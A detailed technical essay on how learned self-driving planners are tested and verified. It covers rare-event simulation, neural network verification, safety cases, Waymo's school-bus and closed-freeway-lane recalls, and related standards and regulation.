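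*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen even with one random number and two regions of failure. A test centred on one region underestimates the total probability of failure, and the variation between runs does not reveal the error. The paper also explains why multilevel splitting has the same weakness if no copies reach one of the regions.

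Their remedy is to train a classifier that draws a boundary around all the failures, erring toward including too much. The software then finds the most probable scenario in each part of the enclosed region and samples around each one. This gives an upper limit on the crash probability instead of a best estimate. The guarantee requires, roughly, that making a dangerous scenario more extreme never makes it safe. A learned planner can break that condition, for example by braking for a very close cut-in but not for a slightly wider one.

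A search for failures can also reduce the risk, because engineers can add each new type of failure it finds to the test distribution. However, they still cannot know whether they have found every type.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic so that its behaviour defines the test distribution. The other cars mostly behave like recorded drivers, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability set by a neural network. Because most decisions keep their natural probability, most of the ratios in the weight stay close to one.

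Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task because crashes were so rare. Training therefore used only the critical moments, when another car's action could noticeably change the chance of a crash, and joined them together as if nothing had happened in between. In the experiment with eight attacking cars, this removed 99.3% of the steps, and training on the rest succeeded.

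They also found that a network trained only on traffic it controlled itself could stop producing some crashes and so never encounter them in its training data, which made the test underestimate the crash rate. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging policy that made a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

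| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

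In the first row, the car crashed in 0.32% of tests with trained traffic. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,300 tests would have been enough, so the unequal weights made the test about ten times as long.

To check the method, the researchers ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The crash rates matched the method's estimates, both overall and by type of crash. However, the ordinary tests produced only about 37 crashes, too few to confirm the rates of uncommon types.

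The track results need more caution. The real car, a Lincoln running Autoware, drove among virtual vehicles and received their positions by radio, so the tests did not check whether it could detect them. The track tests also used simpler traffic models, because the full ones would have required thousands of laps. A type of crash with less than about a 2% chance of occurring in each test could easily be missed in all 156 tests.

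Later researchers have taken up the idea. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to create adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the work as evidence that learning can expose failures, but it deals with the scarcity of crashes by using a risk field to give safety feedback throughout a drive.

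### When several cars have learned planners

Each additional car multiplies the number of possible scenarios. In Feng and colleagues' simulator, a car chooses among 33 actions every tenth of a second, so eight cars have about 1.4 trillion possible combinations of actions at each step. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) states that autonomous systems are hard to validate partly because they interact with many other actors that follow complicated policies.

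Testers also cannot use a learned car as a scripted attacker, because if they force it to cut in, the test no longer shows what its planner would do. They can change only conditions such as starting positions, destinations, sensor errors and message delays, and then let every planner respond. A small change in one car's position may make another car yield, which prevents the dangerous encounter.

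Published methods mostly avoid this problem by limiting the number of other vehicles involved. SafePlanner includes one other vehicle, and Zeng and colleagues use one attacker. When Zeng and colleagues added a second vehicle to block the ego vehicle's escape, only one of ten cases produced an acceptable scenario. Feng and colleagues let one car attack at a time and consider it straightforward to extend their method to several. The weighting formula extends easily, but training several cars to attack together without missing a type of crash could be much harder.

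An estimate also requires the probability of each planner's behaviour. That probability changes whenever a company updates its software, so a result for two makers' cars may no longer hold even if the ego vehicle hasn't changed. Four makers have ten possible pairings, including pairs of cars from the same maker, and an update by one maker affects four of those pairings.

A crash that engineers can reproduce may still not be the fault of one planner. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow street, and each planner expects the car nearer a gap to reverse. One measures from its car's front bumper and the other from its car's centre, so each concludes that the other car is nearer, and both drive forward and collide. Engineers can rerun the scene, replacing each planner in turn with a reference driver. If either replacement prevents the crash, blaming only one planner would be arbitrary. The fault here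 is that the makers never agreed on how to measure the distance to the gap.

### Is the simulation realistic enough?

Importance sampling reproduces the errors of the traffic model. If real drivers cut in five times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be a fifth of the true rate, however many tests the engineers run. When Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, they mean relative to their own simulation of ordinary traffic.

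They built that simulation from large recordings of everyday driving. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, was unsuitable because its default drivers are designed never to crash. Sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit supply more data for simulations of the urban test track, according to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023).

Zeng and colleagues measured realism by comparing simulated and recorded movements using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values in one set must change to match another set. For acceleration, two random halves of the nuScenes recordings differed by 0.15 m/s². The simulated cars that later became attackers differed from the recordings by 0.47 m/s² before editing and 0.89 m/s² afterwards. An attack should look unusual, so the increase is not necessarily a fault. But the measure ignores context,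 so a car that brakes at 4 m/s² for no reason scores the same as one that brakes equally hard to avoid a child.

**Camera images** raise separate problems. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSCALE*, rebuilt recorded streets as three-dimensional models and rendered them from new positions. They discarded reconstructions with a peak signal-to-noise ratio below 27 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5% of the brightness range. The ratio averages the error over all pixels, so a missing brake light or a blurred, distant cyclist would hardly change it. The paper also mentions flickering and unrealistic lighting and shadows as possible flaws.

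Training on these images together with real ones raised planners' scores by up to 2.9 points on navtest, which uses real scenes, and by up to 8.6 on navhard. The navtest gain shows that the images carry useful information about real driving. The navhard gain is harder to interpret because that test's follow-up scenes are made with the same kind of rendering as the training images. The other cars in the simulator follow a simple formula for keeping their distance, so the scenes contain little negotiation.

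World models, which are neural networks that generate future scenes or sensor data in response to the car's actions, could produce a wider variety of situations. But a network trained on very few crashes may generate convincing images of an event that would unfold differently in reality. For importance sampling, engineers would also need to know how probable each generated scene is in traffic, which they can't judge from how realistic it looks.

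The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same planner through the same situations in simulation and on a track, then compare its trajectories and failures. Engineers can do this for a staged cut-in. But if a crash has happened only in simulation, they have to assume that a simulator that is accurate for ordinary driving and near misses is also accurate for that crash.

### What scenario coverage can mean

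A developer who reports 90% coverage may be counting any of several things:

- **Code:** SafePlanner's tests ran 84% of the functions and 63% of the decision branches in the parts of Apollo's planner that the researchers counted. For a neural network, this measure means little, because almost any input runs the same code.
- **Types of situation:** NHTSA has a list of 37 situations that lead to crashes. Zeng and colleagues produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of them, which account for 46.9% of crashes. Four of the 11 had only one valid scenario.
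- **Values within a type:** Six parameters with ten values each give a million versions of a single cut-in, and a failure can still lie between two tested values.
- **Share of driving:** A test set might represent 99.9% of the situations that a car meets, and all the serious crashes might be in the other 0.1%.

Testing a planner in every scenario on a list also doesn't show that it is safe, since it can crash in all of them. The NHTSA list describes how vehicles driven by people crash, so it would not include two automated cars that keep reversing and advancing on a narrow street. A tester would have to add that encounter and repeat it for each pair of planners.

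## Can a learned planner be proved safe?

Scenario tests can miss a failure that lies between two tested values. A formal proof is a mathematical argument about a whole set of situations, so it can cover every value in a range. But it holds only for the network, car and traffic that it describes.

### What a proof has to specify

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a car with a learned planner never hits the car ahead. The statement needs five parts:

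- the network, with its exact weights, so any retraining calls for a new proof
- a model of how the vehicle responds to commands
- the behaviour that other drivers may show, such as braking at up to 8 m/s², along with limits on sensor error and other disturbances
- the set of starting states
- the property, for example that the gap stays above zero for ten seconds

Let x_k be the state of the scene at step k, π the policy, f the vehicle model and w_k whatever the other drivers and disturbances do. The scene then changes according to

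x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k), w_k)

The proof must show that x_k stays in a safe set for every permitted start, every permitted w and every step up to the last.

A proof about the network alone establishes much less, for example that a darker image never changes the steering by more than two degrees. The car could still leave its lane, because each steering error also changes the next image. A closed-loop proof includes that feedback. An engineer can also leave the network out of the proof and show that a simpler component overrides every unsafe action, which is why the backup-horizon filter's guarantee holds for any policy.

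### Bounding a network's output

To verify a network, software must show that the network's output has some property for every input in a given set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that verifiers usually search for a counterexample. Showing that none exists proves the property.

Many of the networks that researchers verify consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Consider a network with two of them that controls following distance. The input x is how far the gap is from its target, in tens of metres, so −1 means ten metres too short. The output a is an acceleration in m/s²:

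h₁ = ReLU(x + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x)

a = h₁ − h₂ − 1

The engineer wants to prove that a never exceeds 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method is to calculate the range of each unit separately. h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1, so a must lie between −2 and 1. This range is too wide to prove the limit, because it includes values above 0.5. But a could equal 1 only if h₁ were 2 and h₂ were 0, which is impossible because h₁ is 2 only when x is 1, and then h₂ is also 1.

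One remedy is to split the inputs into smaller ranges. The same method then gives an upper limit of 0 for x from −1 to 0, 0.5 for x from 0 to 0.5, and 0.5 for x from 0.5 to 1, which proves the property.

Another is to keep track of x by using straight lines as limits. In this range, h₁ is exactly x + 1, and h₂ satisfies

x ≤ h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2

Substituting these into the formula for a gives

(x − 1)/2 ≤ a ≤ 0

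so a lies between −1 and 0, which is its true range. A common verification method called CROWN uses lines of this kind. In a large network, the lines around each unit leave some slack, and the slack accumulates from layer to layer. The computed range can be too wide but never too narrow. If a verifier of this kind fails to prove a property, the property may still be true.

### Steering through fog that nobody simulated

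The largest driving network in published verification work up to late 2026 appears to have 101,888 ReLU units. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained it and three smaller networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. Steering was the only learned control, and the car drove at a constant 20 mph. Two of the networks trained only on clear conditions, while the other two also trained on fog, night and low sun.

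For each of 133 points along a city road, the researchers rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, then blended the two:

image(s) = clear + s(fog − clear)

The fog thickens as s goes from 0 to 1, so the verifier had to handle one unknown number at each point instead of thousands of pixels. It calculated how far any value of s could move the steering from its clear-weather value, and averaged the result along the road. The network passed if the average stayed below the steering error that would take the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds. The check took a few minutes, whereas testing ten strengths of fog at every point, in every combination, would take 10¹³³ drives.

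All six informative verdicts on a simulated highway matched how the networks drove, as did four of the six on the city road. In the other two, a network drove successfully in fog and at night, but the verifier did not approve it. The verifier had checked fog or darkness that varied from point to point, and some of those patterns pushed the steering past the limit.

Ghalan and colleagues also report failures between the test conditions. For a network trained only in clear weather, the average steering error was 0.69 times the limit in full fog but 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41. They use this failure to explain why the car left its lane on every foggy lap. The explanation is doubtful, because those laps used full fog, where the computed error was within the limit. The average probably misses something important, such as the views a car sees once it has started to drift, which are not among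 the 133.

### Following the car through time

A closed-loop proof has to include those views. The software starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's output over that set, and uses the vehicle model to find where the car could be one step later. It then repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets contains a collision, the car is safe for the steps computed.

The exact sets of states that the car can reach are too hard to calculate, so the software encloses each set in a simple shape such as a box. The box includes some states that the car cannot reach, and the next step of the calculation starts from every state in the box.

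Suppose a car is at most one metre from the centre of its lane, and its controller removes half of the offset at each step. After ten steps, the car is within a millimetre of the centre. Now suppose the verification software records only that the offset is between −1 and 1 metre and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, without recording that the two always have opposite signs. Its upper bound on the offset then grows to 1.5 metres after one step and 58 metres after ten.

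Treating many steps as one long formula preserves more of these connections, and splitting the starting set also helps. Both take more computing time.

Each additional vehicle multiplies the number of pieces to check. If four numbers describe each car and the software halves the range of each number, one car gives 16 pieces, two give 256 and four give 65,536. Using a separate box for each car also loses the connection between the cars' decisions. In the motorway merge, car B might always brake when the ego vehicle enters the lane and hold its speed when the ego vehicle waits. Separate boxes would include the case where the ego vehicle enters and B holds its speed, so the proof would fail because of a collision that never happens.

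To account for how two learned planners react to each other, the verifier needs the weights of both networks, and a competitor is unlikely to share its own. Without them, the engineer has to assume the other car could make any lawful movement, and the set of positions it could reach soon covers the road.

*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) cites a 2020 closed-loop case study of a single racing car with a neural network controller. But there appears to be no published closed-loop proof for a full-size learned driving planner, even for one car, and no established record for the number of cars verified together. Guan and colleagues found that the public evidence for end-to-end planners consists mostly of benchmark results. Nath and colleagues put the practical limit of set-based methods at controllers with a few hundred neurons, while Alpamayo 1.5 has more than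 ten billion parameters. Neurons and parameters are different units, but Alpamayo 1.5 is far larger than that limit by either measure.

### Verifying a small controller around a large planner

The method that Nath and colleagues published in September 2025 avoids the size limit by verifying something else. It covers generative planners, such as diffusion planners and vision-language models, and has five steps:

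1. The large planner proposes a path to the goal.
2. A small neural network, with about 100 neurons or fewer, steers the robot along it by looking at the distance to the next few points.
3. The software calculates everywhere the robot could go while following this path, from any start in a chosen region and with any disturbance up to a set size.
4. If the result never touches an obstacle and ends inside the goal, the path goes into a library.
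5. In operation, the planner proposes a new path, and the robot follows the most similar one in the library.

The estimates stay tight because the small controller pulls the robot back towards the path, and because the software accumulates little approximation error when the network is small. When the researchers applied the calculation to a planner network with 756 neurons, the computed region grew without limit, although the robot's real trajectories stayed close together.

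The planner can have millions of parameters because the proof treats its path as a fixed list of points. The proof therefore shows that the robot will be safe on the paths in the library, not that the planner is safe.

The researchers tested the method on simple vehicle models in simulation:

| System | Numbers describing its state | Time covered by the proof | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, a simple wheeled vehicle | 4 | 10 s | 101 s |
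| Quadcopter moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 5 s | 123 s |
| Quadcopter moving in three dimensions | 12 | 5 s | 2,153 s |

They also tried it on a real wheeled robot, with paths from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the robot stayed inside the computed region.

Random sampling can miss rare collisions, as one quadcopter test shows. In a million random simulations of a single path, the quadcopter hit the obstacle seven times. At that rate, 100,000 simulations would have had about an even chance of finding no collision. The computed region overlapped the obstacle, so the method would have rejected the path. But the region is an overestimate, so it can overlap an obstacle that the quadcopter would never reach. The overlap therefore does not certify a possible collision, although Nath and colleagues say it does. The simulations proved that a collision could happen.

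In another test, 78.5% of 126 paths from a diffusion planner were safe when the quadcopter followed them directly, and 94.4% with the small controller. With the library, the researchers certified every start in the region. The difference was larger for paths from a vision-language model, where the controller alone was safe in only 16% of 50 trials. A learned control barrier function, tested on the unicycle, kept 46.4% of 1,000 runs safe.

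These tests were much simpler than traffic. The obstacles stood still at known positions, nothing else moved, and the quadcopters flew in a space five metres across. The proofs took between one and 36 minutes, while a driving planner replaces its plan several times a second. Preparing the library in advance helps, since checking stored regions against a new arrangement of obstacles took only 0.12 seconds. An engineer could try checking the stored regions against the reachable sets of other cars in the same way. That would need a library for every road shape and speed, and it would still treat other drivers as moving obstacles that do not respond to the car being planned for.

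### Combining proofs with tests and assumptions

Engineers can prove properties of some parts of a car but can only test others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines both kinds of evidence. The engineer divides the system into components and writes a contract for each, stating what it guarantees and under what conditions. Evidence for a contract can be a proof checked in Lean, a set of simulations, or an assumption with a stated probability. The tool then calculates a lower limit on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement.

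Their main example is a simplified emergency braking system. Radar, laser and camera sensors each estimate the distance to the car ahead, and the software uses the median. The evidence comes from three places:

- **Assumptions:** The radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser is accurate without rain or snow. Full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time.
- **Proofs:** If two of the three sensors are accurate, so is the median, whatever the other one reports. The control software always brakes fully when the measured distance is too short.
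- **Tests:** Simulations cover the scenes in which the radar or laser conditions do not hold.

The proofs and assumptions about the sensors covered 35% of scenes, so the researchers could spend all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, this combined method guaranteed that the car would keep its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% when they simulated every kind of scene. The combined method took 15 minutes to exceed 91.55%. In a second example, with a drone flying along a wall, the guarantees were 99.81% with the combined method and 99.61% with simulation alone.

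The efficiency gain is real, but a guarantee of 94.59% still allows a failure in one case out of 18. The braking assumption alone would cap the total at 99%. The guarantee also applies only to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference from real roads to future work. For learned planners, the most useful feature may be that engineers can retest one component after an update and keep the evidence for the rest.

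### Do the assumptions carry the risk?

The main argument for proof is that no amount of testing covers every case. The seven collisions in a million runs show how easily a test can miss a rare collision. Engineers also have to write down their assumptions to construct a proof.

Critics reply that a proof moves the risk into its assumptions, where it is harder to see. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Specifications are often wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark of 161 formal program specifications and found arguable errors in 80 of them. The benchmark's creators had accepted all 80 specifications. These were for short programs, and a specification for a junction with cyclists would be much harder to write.

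If a proof rules out collisions only while an assumption holds, collisions could still happen as often as the assumption fails. Suppose other drivers brake harder than the proof allows once every 100,000 miles. The proof then permits up to ten collisions per million miles, about 15 times Waymo's measured rate of injury crashes. The true rate would be far lower, because most hard braking does not lead to a crash, but the proof cannot establish that.

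Supporters can answer that testing depends on assumptions too. A simulator contains a model of other drivers, and errors in that model are harder to see than an error in a stated braking limit of 8 m/s². A fleet can also check the limit directly by measuring how often other cars brake harder than that. This takes far less driving than measuring a crash rate, because hard braking is much more common than crashes. The result would remain useful after the fleet updated its own planner, provided the update did not change how others drive around it.

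This answer works well for limits on braking or speed, but less well for the images a camera might produce. Ghalan and colleagues think verification of driving networks is limited by how disturbances are described, rather than by the mathematics. Verifiers often allow every pixel to change by a small amount. If that amount is large enough to turn a daytime image into a night-time one, the allowed images also include countless ones that no camera could take, and a network may fail on those without being dangerous.

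### What machine-written proofs change

Writing proofs about software used to take experts years, but AI has greatly reduced the work. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that each of 239 test programs built from the libraries finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for any input under 64 MB. Claude also patched bugs it found.

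A separate program called Rocq checked every proof, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an especially good use of language models. If a model produces a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

The same approach could help with the conventional code in a self-driving car. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the Lean proofs for their braking example by hand. Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone example, which was about as complex, in a few minutes. A manufacturer could use such proofs to show that its safety filter implements its formulas correctly, and redo them after every software update.

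However, the Anthropic proofs rely on a model of the processor and operating system, which people designed and can describe exactly. No comparable description of other drivers exists. A proof that a program calculates RSS distances correctly would not show that the assumed braking rates are right.

Engineers also learn little about a neural network from proofs about the code that runs it. This code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a proof that the software never crashes would hold even if the network's weights were random. To prove that a network detects every cyclist, an engineer would need a formula that determines which images contain a cyclist. Nobody has such a formula, so developers still have to measure how often their cars miss a cyclist.

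## What have public roads revealed that testing missed?

Some faults in a planner show up only after release, when cars meet situations that engineers did not test. Two groups of faults in Waymo's software are well documented, because a US manufacturer that recalls a vehicle must describe the defect to NHTSA. For a robotaxi, a recall is usually a software update that the operator sends to its own cars. In both cases, Waymo's cars continued to make similar mistakes after the update.

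### Driving on past stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month.

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The software already had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The rule did not cause this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority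 vehicle, so the car drove on.

The fault therefore lay in prediction and in the ranking of two rules. Perception does not seem to have been at fault, because the recall concerns cars that had stopped or were stopping for the bus.

A test of the new prediction software alone could have missed this, since its forecasts may have been more accurate on average. A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed it too. Engineers needed a closed-loop test of the complete software in which the bus stayed put for as long as real buses do, with other traffic that the car might appear to be blocking. The condition for passing uses the "until" of temporal logic:

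after stopping for the bus, speed = 0 until the red lights go off

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

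Austin's school district counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. The Robot Report describes one in which a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates. Some of those five cars may not have received the update yet. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* mentions a further violation on 1 December, which a delayed update cannot explain.

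On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess the software fix for school bus violations and find the causes of the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the incident total is confidential and that opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

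The rate of incidents may have fallen after the fix even though most of them happened later, because the cars drove many more miles in that period. Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, or roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November. If they averaged 3.5 million miles a week over the next 50 weeks, they drove about 175 million. Equal numbers of incidents in the two periods would then mean a 90% lower rate. But if all the later incidents happened by March, after perhaps 50 million miles, the reduction would be only about 64%. The violations still continued after the fix, and their cause is not public.

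### Entering closed freeway lanes

In April and May 2026, Waymo recorded 13 events in which its cars entered freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports later events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix (six events) |
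| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updated its cars, and resumed freeway driving from 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more closed-lane events |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo filed two further recalls, one of them for closed lanes |

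Waymo said that in the spring events the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first is a fault in perceiving or interpreting the scene, and the second is a fault in planning. The June update addressed both and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures.

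The cause of the autumn events is not public, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

The California DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving because of "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective measures, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The restriction applies to both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

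News reports give different numbers of recalled vehicles. The June filing covers 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a person. Rivers gives 4,488 for the November recalls, which also include the sixth generation. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 for November, but that report probably repeated the June figure.

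A test with cones on an otherwise empty road would have checked only whether the car recognised a closure. To expose the planning fault, the test also needed a hazard in the open lane, such as a slow lorry, that made the closed lane seem like a better option. For the Phoenix cases, engineers needed a ramp that was signed as closed but still open on the car's map. After the June update, they also needed closure layouts that they had not used to develop the fix.

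All 13 spring events happened on three days, presumably because cars with the same software kept arriving at the same closures. A test of one car cannot show how many others will follow it before someone blocks the route. Engineers could add a test that simulates a fleet and its support staff and counts the cars that enter a closure after the first one.

Suspending freeway driving narrows the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The recall filing does not define that domain, so it is unclear whether it was meant to include construction zones. Excluding them would not have solved the problem, because the car would still have had to recognise a construction zone to avoid it.

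### Three other failures in traffic

The second November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the Waymo followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo completed an update on 6 November. The car may have moved because it could no longer see the officer, in which case it needed to retain the last instruction. Waymo has not publicly explained the fault in that much detail. A suitable test would have a lorry pass between the car and the officer.

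Flooded roads led to a Waymo recall in May. On faster roads, a car could detect a flooded lane but respond wrongly, slowing down instead of stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. A test that began when the child appeared would measure only the car's braking, not whether it should have approached more slowly. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating.

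### Do recalls show that oversight works?

Waymo presents its recalls as part of a working safety system. In *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025), the company says, "Holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better."

The school-bus case offers some support for this view. Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first event, and the company updated every affected car before it filed the recall. No comparable process can correct thousands of human drivers within two weeks.

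Critics can reply that stopping for a school bus is a basic rule that Waymo should have tested thoroughly. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, yet the August release made them behave worse around school buses. Much of the pressure to fix these problems also came from outside the company, including from video of the Atlanta car, the Austin district's letter and California's freeway ban.

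A single recall is consistent with either view, but a problem that recurs after a fix is stronger evidence of weak testing. Waymo judged its cars ready to return to freeways in June, but they were entering closed lanes again by October. The later events may have had a different cause, and without Waymo's freeway mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether such events had become rarer. Still, the tests behind the June decision evidently did not cover the closures the cars met that autumn.

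The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety, because a company that looks harder for defects will find more. It would be more useful to know who discovered each defect, how long the fix took, and how often the same behaviour occurred per mile afterwards.

### Arguing that a release is safe

A company cannot test everything before release, so it needs an argument for why its evidence is sufficient. A safety case sets out that argument as a claim, supporting claims and evidence for each. For the school-bus rule, the supporting claims might be:

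1. The car recognises a stopped school bus and its flashing lights, as tests on recorded and staged scenes show.
2. The planner keeps the car stationary until the lights go off, as closed-loop tests show.
3. No other rule can override this one, as a review of the rules and tests of the complete software show.
4. Monitoring will detect violations quickly, as trials with deliberately inserted violations show.

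Waymo's August release undermined the third claim, although the engineers had changed the prediction software, not the rule. After every software change, engineers should therefore identify each claim whose evidence depends on the changed part and repeat those tests. This is harder when the planner is one large neural network, because retraining can change any of its behaviour.

Waymo has to show that its vehicles are safe only in the conditions where they operate. The Austin school district asked the company to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo would do so. The pause would have reduced the risk while engineers confirmed the fix, but it would also have interrupted the service.

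Every release carries some remaining risk, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations. That comparison matters for the total risk to children, but a school district can reasonably expect a car that detects the flashing lights to stay stopped every time.

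Monitoring after release tests whether the safety case was right. As an invented example, suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass one stopped school bus in 10,000, and the fleet meets 1,000 a day. It should then expect 0.7 violations a week. If the claim were true, the chance of five or more in a given week would be below 0.1%, so five should be enough for the company to stop its cars from driving near schools. A company can set such a threshold before release, when it is under less pressure to keep an existing service running.

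### What three standards ask for

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. Developers who follow it write a safety case, have it independently assessed, and use safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds after release. The standard lists many hazards and topics for them to consider, but it does not prescribe particular road tests or set a maximum crash rate.

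ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a planner misjudging a school bus. A radar failure is outside its main scope. Developers look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, change the design, and test the known hazardous scenarios. They must then argue that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low, and watch for new ones after release. The interaction between Waymo's prediction software and its priority-vehicle rule was an unknown hazard until the cars reached the road.

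ISO 34502, also from 2022, describes how to build and run scenario tests. Developers derive scenarios from the operating conditions and consider difficulties with perception, other road users' behaviour and vehicle control. They then check whether the system avoids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The standard covers limited-access highways, so it applies to closed freeway lanes but not to most school-bus stops. It also leaves out traffic-flow efficiency, so cars could do well on these tests and still block a road.

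None of these standards guarantees that a developer will think of the right scenario. A reviewer following UL 4600 might have asked whether another rule could override the requirement to stay stopped, but only if the safety case described the rules in enough detail.

### Which laws require evidence about the planner?

The United States has no federal approval process that examines a planner before release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA's main powers over planners apply after release, when it can require crash reports, investigate defects and order recalls.

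California is phasing in stricter rules that it adopted in April 2026. They require a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before applying to deploy ordinary cars, a company must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. A separate regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may charge passengers. It approved a Waymo filing in August (CPUC, 2026).

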